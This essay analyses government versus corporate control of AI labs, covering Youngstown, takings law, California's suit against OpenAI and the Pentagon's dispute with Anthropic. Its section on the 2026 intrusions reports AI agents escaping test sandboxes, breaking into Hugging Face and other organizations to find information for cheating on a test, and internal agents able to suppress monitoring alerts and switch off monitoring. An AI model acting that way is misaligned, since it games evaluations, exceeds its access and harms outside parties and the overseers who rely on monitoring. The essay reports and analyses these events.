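In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the president because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

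Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. He put Truman in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes.

A president who seized an AI lab today would have trouble finding a statute to rely on. The Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A section of the 1948 selective service law is still in the U.S. Code and lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. But it covers only articles that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and a model that businesses also use hardly fits that description.

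Congress could pass a law nationalizing an AI company, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for what it took, normally at market value. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property for this purpose since 1984, so model weights would probably count. Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading. By comparison, the record defense budget that the administration sought in 2026 was $1.5 trillion, according to CBS News. Taking a copy of the weights and leaving the lab with its own might cost much less than buying the company. Ordinary safety regulation usually requires no compensation, which is a practical reason to try it before nationalization.

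*Youngstown* protects a lab from the president but not from Congress. The case reassures people who fear that state control would concentrate power, because the president had to return the steel mills he had seized, even in wartime. A lab can also go to court to defend a refusal, so the law that restrains companies also protects their vetoes.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Hundreds of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the incident on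 21 July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It said the agents had been looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also escaped their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's agents had also taken data from Australian government websites. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Only 27 of those cases were public, according to NBC News reporting cited in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*.

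SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it did not cover the attack. The law requires a report on loss of control only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody did. It also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, has called the gap a mistake.

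Legislators weakened the law before passing it. An analysis by a California Assembly committee lists amendments that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Engadget reports that OpenAI asked California after the attack to require monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI had opposed the state's more ambitious bill in 2024.

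State officials turned to older laws. In August a coalition of attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to City & State PA (2026). In September California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach. A private lawsuit that month asked a court to stop the company's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several labs by then, although Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

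California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that the company created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

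Anthropic's intrusions support OpenAI's claim that the problem is common, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta's office was examining both companies in September. The claim is a poor legal defense, since one company's failures don't excuse another's, but it does give reason to doubt that one lawsuit will solve the problem.

The suit is good evidence that the labs are subject to law. California did not need an AI statute to bring it, and if the state wins, a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and hold the company in contempt if it disobeyed. The Unfair Competition Law also allows fines of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the fines would total a trivial $200,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every customer OpenAI misled.

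The suit is weaker evidence that anyone outside OpenAI controls its models. The attack lasted less than three days, but the state took four months to file its complaint, and the case may take years to decide. When the complaint was filed, none of the proceedings had produced a fine or a criminal charge. Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases because the main federal hacking offenses require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI says no human directed the attack. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the company had the necessary intent, which is much harder than proving carelessness.

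California also depends on OpenAI for information. According to Stanciuc, the complaint says the company answered the September subpoena mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted documents. The Associated Press reports a further allegation that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If OpenAI couldn't always see what its agents were doing, a state office reading its reports afterward would see even less. The office couldn't check the company's work the way Volokh's householder can inspect a painted wall, because the reports would leave out any intrusion that nobody had noticed.

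### Permission before the fact

None of the American laws above requires a lab to get an official's approval before it trains, keeps or internally uses a dangerous model. They mostly make the lab explain its precautions and report certain failures. In some other private industries, public officials can intervene before harm occurs. A company needs a federal license to run a nuclear reactor, and inspectors can make it shut the reactor down. Bank regulators can examine a bank's books and take over a failing bank before its depositors lose their money.

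So the reply is wrong about how much control the public has over the labs today. It is more persuasive as a claim about what regulation could achieve. Legislators could require licenses for the most capable models, put inspectors inside the labs, and give a regulator the power to stop a training run. This possibility is enough to threaten premise (5), that only state ownership or operation will work.

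Governments might not act in time. On 4 September 2026, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked the labs to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They wrote that progress was likely to exceed "the current speed of government action", according to KTVU, but added that the pact should not replace legislation. Aschenbrenner made much the same prediction about regulation in 2024, but it is more convincing from the lawmakers because they write the regulations themselves.

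California is considering stronger measures. An executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September brought forward some deadlines for the auditing laws by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier labs and creating a government-verified "kill switch", Mondaq reports. If state officials could operate the switch, it would be clear who can disable a model. But if it worked on models the Pentagon was using, a governor would have the same kind of veto over military operations that critics don't want a company's chief executive to have. Federal law would probably override California in that case.

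## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the court rulings

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to allow two uses. In February 2026 the Trump administration accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from defense systems and contracts. In August a federal court in California struck down the designation under one statute, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other.

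### The contract and its two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning warfare using weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

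The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months.

The limits were only promises by the buyer. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon or its contractors, it could not alter the model, switch it off or read what users typed into it. The state held the model and decided how to use it, while the company's right to refuse existed only in the contract. SpaceX had far more practical power over Ukraine's Starlink terminals than Anthropic had over its model.

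### From "any lawful use" to an ultimatum

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fight without supervision. Starting in December, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without supervision. He also said that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans, so obeying the law would not rule out mass surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

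Michael later told the California court that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. This is the best evidence for the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since a commander who has to phone a supplier for permission depends on that supplier. But the existing contract banned the use outright, so allowing exceptions by phone would have given the military more freedom. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

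The two sides also disagreed about a remark that an Anthropic executive made to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's use in a military operation. The government did not name the executive. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave the court press reports that identified the operation as the American capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, in January. Michael took the remark as questioning whether the use was proper. The Northern District of California could not tell whether the executive had doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not claim that the company had tried to stop anything, and he wrote in his own memo that the contract clearly permitted the use. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

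Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from every federal agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

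One of these threats implies that Claude is dangerous, and the other that it is indispensable. Although critics have called them contradictory, they are not strictly so, since a buyer has most reason to fear an unreliable supplier when it can't do without the product. However, carrying out the second threat would have put Claude deeper into military systems without increasing the Pentagon's trust in the people who trained it.

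Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, which no domestic company had received before, and forbade anyone doing business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. As an example, the Northern District of California (2026) wrote in an earlier opinion that a company using Claude for its customer-service chatbot could no longer have been a defense contractor.

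Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

### What OpenAI and the others accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Hegseth's January instruction required any new AI contract to allow every lawful use, so OpenAI and other suppliers presumably accepted the clause that Anthropic rejected. Hegseth's remark about vendors who would never have a veto suggests the same.

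OpenAI's deal reportedly also included a "safety layer". In a memo to staff published by The Information, Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about the deal was lies. He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his account needs some caution. The layer's function matters more than either company's description of it. If it lets OpenAI block requests, OpenAI has more practical control over military use than Anthropic ever had, even under a contract that allows all lawful uses. If it only records requests or repeats existing law, the Pentagon got the terms it wanted.

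### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon sent Anthropic two designation letters, each citing a different law. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to designations under the broader law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged that designation there and challenged the other, along with Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, in a trial court in California.

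| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
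| Ruling | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| First Amendment | The government punished Anthropic's speech | The government acted on a refused contract term |

The courts had already taken different approaches in the spring. In March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures before her in California, though her order (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court compared a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during an active conflict.

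### The California ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the narrower statute. She reasoned, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary engaged in sabotage or subversion. Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings also went beyond the law, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain purchases but not organize a boycott. The statute requires the secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would work, and neither Michael's memo nor the rest of the government's file discussed alternatives. Lin also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to some kind of hearing before the government acted.

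Her First Amendment ruling depended on motive. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin replied that the two limits had been in place for about two years, during which officials praised Claude and nobody called the company a risk. The government also said it feared secret changes to the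 model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that it would have considered Anthropic a risk even if the company had signed.

The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. Amodei's statement of 26 February both criticized the Pentagon publicly and announced the company's refusal, so the punishment the next day could have been a response to either. The officials' language and the breadth of the ban are more convincing. The Pentagon did not need to stop a contractor from using Claude to answer customers' questions in order to address a concern about its weapons.

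### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The case depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word appears in a list with sabotage and malicious functions, so Congress must have meant something hostile. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", and concluded that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (both quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). He considered it manipulation that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to RedState, he called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions".

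The statute's wording gives Katsas's reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others don't require malice. His reading also explains how the two rulings can coexist, because only the law in the California case mentions an adversary.

But on his reading, every major lab manipulates its models, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. The secretary would still have to find that there was a significant risk to national security and that no milder remedy was available. Courts usually defer to such findings, so the secretary's judgment would be the main limit on the power.

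Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor in Anthropic's position must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

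The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly explaining the exclusion and letting Anthropic contest it afterward. On the First Amendment claim, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on AI policy.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed with Lin partly because the two courts were reviewing different actions. A ban on Claude in military systems looks much more like a contracting decision than a government-wide ban or a boycott does. But Lin also found retaliation in the narrower designation, which Hegseth signed on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld. He is unlikely to have been punishing speech in one designation and not in the other, so one of the courts is probably wrong about his motive.

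### Could Anthropic have sabotaged the model?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. At a hearing early in the litigation, government lawyer Eric Hamilton said the worry was that the company would "manipulate the software" instead of just raising concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

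The government could not support its claim about interference during a war. Anthropic gave evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company has no access to it. To alter Claude's behavior, Anthropic would have to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this in California. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government also abandoned the claim in the D.C. Circuit. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. After that, its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

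The D.C. Circuit's majority therefore relied on what Anthropic could do before delivery. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defense system might "fail to engage". He also cited the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform, and noted that Claude had already refused tasks for government users. The incident the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

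The evidence against this one company is weak. A health agency had the wrong version of the product, and an executive made a remark that nobody has fully explained. The general worry is much stronger, because tests showing that a model answers ordinary military requests may still miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. A company that openly objects to a use also has more reason than its competitors to train a model against that use.

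However, a signed contract does not remove this risk, because a lab could accept "all lawful uses" and still deliver a model that refuses some of them, either because the lab intended it or because training had unintended effects. The Pentagon would need better tests in either case. If no test is good enough for a weapon that must fire when ordered, that is a reason to keep every such model out of that weapon.

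### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. That is probably an exaggeration for contractors that sell trucks, but not for those that sell AI models. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon had not given it the notice and chance to respond that the statute requires. The majority had treated such shortfalls as harmless because an earlier response would not have changed the secretary's mind. That reasoning would weaken the requirement most when an official has already decided.

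Most of the outside briefs favor Anthropic. Before its September ruling, the D.C. Circuit listed fifteen on the company's side, from groups including retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities. On 20 October, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the court to rehear the case, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The number of briefs is weak evidence about the law, though it is harder to dismiss the retired officers as ignorant of what commanders need.

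The government had one outside supporter in the original case, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. After the California ruling, he said that a company may decline the military's business but can't expect to become part of its systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a Trump-aligned think tank opposed the rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. Those statements make it harder to argue that officials should treat Anthropic's models like ordinary software, but they could also support the company's refusal to let the models fire weapons unsupervised.

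The administration opposed rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is surprising, since the case concerns the first use of the power against an American AI lab. As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

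The National Law Review explains that, for now, defense contractors have to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, although Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the measures she reviewed. But the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, while the removal order was in force, according to news reports in the California case.

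### Excluding a supplier and compelling one

Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, but they disagree about how much further it may go. Unless the full D.C. Circuit reverses the panel, the Pentagon may use section 4713 to exclude a supplier, and to make its contractors do the same, because of limits the supplier openly trains into its model.

Neither court decided whether the government can force a lab to supply a model without limits. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. Trump also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the phase-out. The company had repeatedly offered to help with the transition, so his power to carry out that threat went untested.

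Judge Lin considered whether officials had broken a statute and punished speech, and the D.C. Circuit considered whether Hegseth had acted within the powers Congress gave him. Neither court considered whether a private company should control such technology. A ruling that Hegseth may treat Anthropic's limits as a risk does not establish that the company has no right to its model.

Excluding Anthropic is also an odd remedy for the problem Hegseth described. It ended most of the company's influence over how the military uses AI, but Anthropic kept its model weights, its researchers and its power to decide who else gets its best models. If the objection is that unelected executives should not hold decisive military power, losing a customer does not take that power from them, even though Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

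The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because, as Hegseth told Amodei, it had other vendors. If one lab had a model that no competitor could match, the government would have to accept that lab's terms, do without the model, or try to force the lab to comply.

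## The argument over corporate limits on military use

After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, commentators argued for weeks about whether a company should be able to limit what an army does with its product, a question the courts did not decide. People often confused two of the arguments against the company. Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, argued that limits like Anthropic's take decisions away from elected leaders, who have the right to make them. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that the state will win such a conflict because no state will put up with a company whose power rivals its own.

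### Luckey's argument from democracy

In a post that Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* reproduces, Luckey asked whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military. His argument starts from the vagueness of contract terms. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recounts one of his examples, a ban on targeting innocent civilians. It sounds harmless, but somebody has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. An exception for defensive weapons raises the same problem. A carrier group off a hostile coast may be defensive to the Americans and offensive to the country it faces. In steps:

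1. Terms such as "autonomous", "defensive" and "civilian" need judgment before anyone can apply them.
2. Whoever makes that judgment is making military policy.
3. In a democracy, military policy belongs to elected leaders.
4. So a supplier should not impose such terms and enforce its own reading of them.

The second step depends on how the supplier enforces its terms. If a limit exists only in a contract, the Pentagon is the first to interpret it. A supplier that disagrees can complain, sue or decline to renew, and a judge may settle what "autonomous" means. Anthropic's limits worked mostly this way, because the company could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered. If a supplier trains the limit into the model, the supplier's interpretation takes effect immediately in every copy, and a commander may have no way to correct it during an operation. Luckey's argument is much stronger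 in that case, whatever the contract says.

The Pentagon's preferred clause also requires judgment, because "lawful" is a vague word. Luckey can answer that officials who work for an elected president should make that judgment. But then he is objecting to who interprets the terms, and he can't reject Anthropic's terms merely because they need interpreting.

Dean Ball, whom the Hoover Institution describes as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, agrees with Luckey up to a point. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that defense contracts routinely limit how products are used. A satellite company may exclude certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. Ball distinguishes these technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer that tells the air force a jet isn't certified above some altitude is setting a technical limit,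 but it would be setting a policy limit if it forbade the air force to fly the jet there. He thinks the military probably should not accept policy limits and firms should not ask for them.

On this test, Anthropic's limit on weapons is fairly easy to defend, because Dario Amodei's main reason for it was that current models are too unreliable to fight unsupervised. The limit on surveillance is harder to defend because it is plainly a policy choice. Thompson, by contrast, found the surveillance limit compelling and the weapons limit weak, because a country has a military precisely to make judgments about weapons.

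Ball also points out that the Biden administration agreed to both limits and that the Trump administration reviewed and accepted them in July 2025, so an elected government had consented to them. Wiblin adds that a far-sighted defense secretary might want such limits to restrain a less scrupulous successor. Luckey could reply that officials should not use a private contract to bind the next government. That would be a good objection to a permanent restriction, but this was a two-year agreement that the Pentagon was free to end.

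Wiblin's main objection is that "believing in democracy" can mean either accepting that elected leaders decide what the government does or believing that everybody must help them do it. He accepts the first and thinks the second belongs in China or North Korea. This slightly overstates the contrast, because democracies have also conscripted soldiers and ordered factories to fill military contracts first. But they have usually done so under laws that legislatures passed for that purpose and courts could review. Democracies normally protect the freedom to refuse to sell and sometimes suspend it, so a government that wants to override it should have to identify the law that allows it to do so.

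### Thompson's argument from power

In January 2026 Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asked what would follow if the comparison were literally true:

1. Nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but not North Korea.
2. If AI becomes comparably powerful, a company that controls it is building a power base that could rival the US military.
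3. No government will tolerate an independent power of that kind.
4. So either Anthropic leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson concedes that current models are "obviously not yet so powerful" as to rival the military. His argument is about where AI is heading, and it makes some sense for a government to act before a rival becomes too strong to control. When Anthropic later described its Mythos model as too dangerous to release, Stratechery was skeptical but added that the claim, if true, raised "even deeper concerns".

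Thompson predicts that a government would crush a company that threatened it, much as Aschenbrenner claims that Washington would not leave superintelligence to startups. This prediction does not depend on elections, since a dictator would be at least as quick to crush such a company. So even if Thompson is right, he has not supported premise (2), the moral claim that only publicly authorized bodies may hold decisive power.

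Readers accused Thompson of endorsing fascism in his essay. The day the dispute began, he told the talk show TBPN that the essay was "not a normative article" and that he wished he had included that caveat. The text partly supports him, since he sets aside Luckey's democratic argument as good but different and calls his own "much more basic and brutal".

But the essay also takes sides. Thompson writes that if somebody must wield unimaginable power, he would prefer the US government to Amodei. He warns that people who cheer for an unelected executive are heading toward a more despotic future, and he tells Anthropic to align itself with reality. Stratechery called the company's position "intolerable" in its own one-line summary of the essay. Thompson told TBPN that he had meant intolerable to people with power, not to himself. That fits the four steps above but not the whole essay, which also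 makes a democratic argument much like Luckey's.

Wiblin accepts much of Thompson's prediction but objects to the conclusion Thompson draws from it. Wiblin argues that punishment isn't acceptable just because a powerful actor is likely to impose it. The likelihood of punishment gives Anthropic a prudent reason to give in, as a threat gives a shopkeeper a reason to pay protection money, but it does not give the government a right to make the threat. Wiblin also denied that resisting was naive, because the company had a good chance of winning in court. The courts have since split, so resisting has only partly succeeded.

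Thompson's support for open models, whose weights anyone can download, is hard to reconcile with his third step. He favors them because he thinks widely available AI is the best defense against AI. But if states cannot tolerate one company having a capability like nuclear weapons, they would hardly tolerate everyone having it.

### Smith's monopoly on force

The economics writer Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, thinks Thompson's argument has to prevail. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he bases this view on the state's monopoly on force. He argues that if a private militia can defeat the state, the state can no longer make laws or protect anybody. Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs, and Smith thinks a company that keeps full control of an AI as powerful as a nuclear bomb is asking for an exception to these limits.

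He does not think competition between labs would help. If several companies each controlled a superintelligence, he expects their chief executives would rule as warlords and governments would become "legacy" organizations. He concludes that Anthropic must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on force.

Smith and Thompson both conflate submitting to the state with submitting to a customer. A company submits to the state's monopoly on force by obeying the law and not using force without permission, and to a customer by accepting the customer's terms. Anthropic had done the first but declined the second, and Weber's definition doesn't require a firm to sell to the army. Smith does have a strong argument against a future company that could defeat the army, but such a company would be just as dangerous if it had signed every contract the Pentagon offered.

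Smith's second proposal, that the government regulate AI agents as weapons, is more useful. He argues that an individual could do enormous harm with one, and imagines a heartbroken teenager who tricks a coding agent into designing a lethal virus and finding a laboratory to mail it to him. Smith admits that people also kill with cars, which governments allow because a ban would wreck the economy, and he expects the same trade-off with agents. In March he suspected that governments had not acted because nobody had yet used agents as weapons. Four months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, so rules aimed only at malicious users would not have covered that attack.

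Regulating AI as a weapon would not by itself have settled the Pentagon dispute, because a license to sell an agent to the public can set strict safety conditions without specifying what terms the company may offer the army. Banning private possession of the most dangerous models would satisfy the legitimacy argument, but Congress would have to apply the ban to every lab.

### Did the government fear a rival power?

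Wiblin doubts that fear of private power explains what officials did. A government that had just concluded companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would worry about all of them. It would ask Congress for new powers, protect the designs from Chinese spies and try to keep researchers on its side. Instead, the administration punished one company over a contract and signed with its competitors, even though their looser terms made them no less powerful.

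Ball, who worked in the Trump administration, gives another reason for doubt. He says its officials think AI progress began to level off in the summer of 2025, around the release of GPT-5. If he is right about their views, they had little reason to fear that Anthropic would rival the military. Ball is a critic of the decision, and some officials may not have shared this view. Still, his account fits better with the main complaint from Hegseth and his staff, that a supplier had tried to dictate terms.

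This makes the events of February 2026 weak evidence for Thompson's prediction about a future government that does believe it faces a rival, but it doesn't refute the prediction.

### When a refusal becomes a veto

Anthropic's defenders say it declined to take part, while its critics say it tried to overrule the government. The same contract terms can amount to a refusal or a veto, depending on whether the government can replace the supplier before it needs to act. If it can, it remains free to act without that supplier's help, but otherwise the terms stop it from acting.

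The first consideration is how many suppliers the Pentagon has. Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier thought it had plenty. In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), they noted that users prefer the best models to the second or even tenth best only about six times in ten, and that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which no company can withdraw.

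According to Ball, only Claude could do classified work until very shortly before the break. In his statement, Amodei described it as "extensively deployed" for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon also relied on Claude indirectly, because other contractors had built products on it and so were bound by its terms. President Trump gave agencies up to six months to remove it. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* cites multiple reports that the military used Claude in the Iran strikes that began hours after the talks collapsed. Anthropic had no ability to cut off the service that night, and Wiblin says the contract did not allow a sudden cut-off either. If Anthropic had been able to do so, its refusal might have worked as a veto for some time.

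Officials worried most about a refusal during an operation. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports their concern that Anthropic might raise questions about deployments "at critical junctures", which the company denied. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *I’m glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel imagined Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off Starlink during a war Musk considered unjust. Patel said no military can give a contractor a kill switch for technology it relies on, and that as defense secretary he would probably have refused to use Anthropic's models too, but he objected to the government also punishing the company.

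| Case | Other suppliers | Time to replace | Can the supplier stop it in use? | Effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink near Kherson, 2022 | None on that scale | Years | Yes, at once | Veto |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Several labs, but only Claude for classified work until very recently | Up to six months, on the government's schedule | No, though it could train refusals into later models | Refusal, with some delay |
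| OpenAI, after its Pentagon deal | Several | Probably months | Perhaps, depending on what its safety layer does | Unclear |
| A future lab with no close competitor | None | Longer than the emergency | Depends on who has the weights | Probably a veto |

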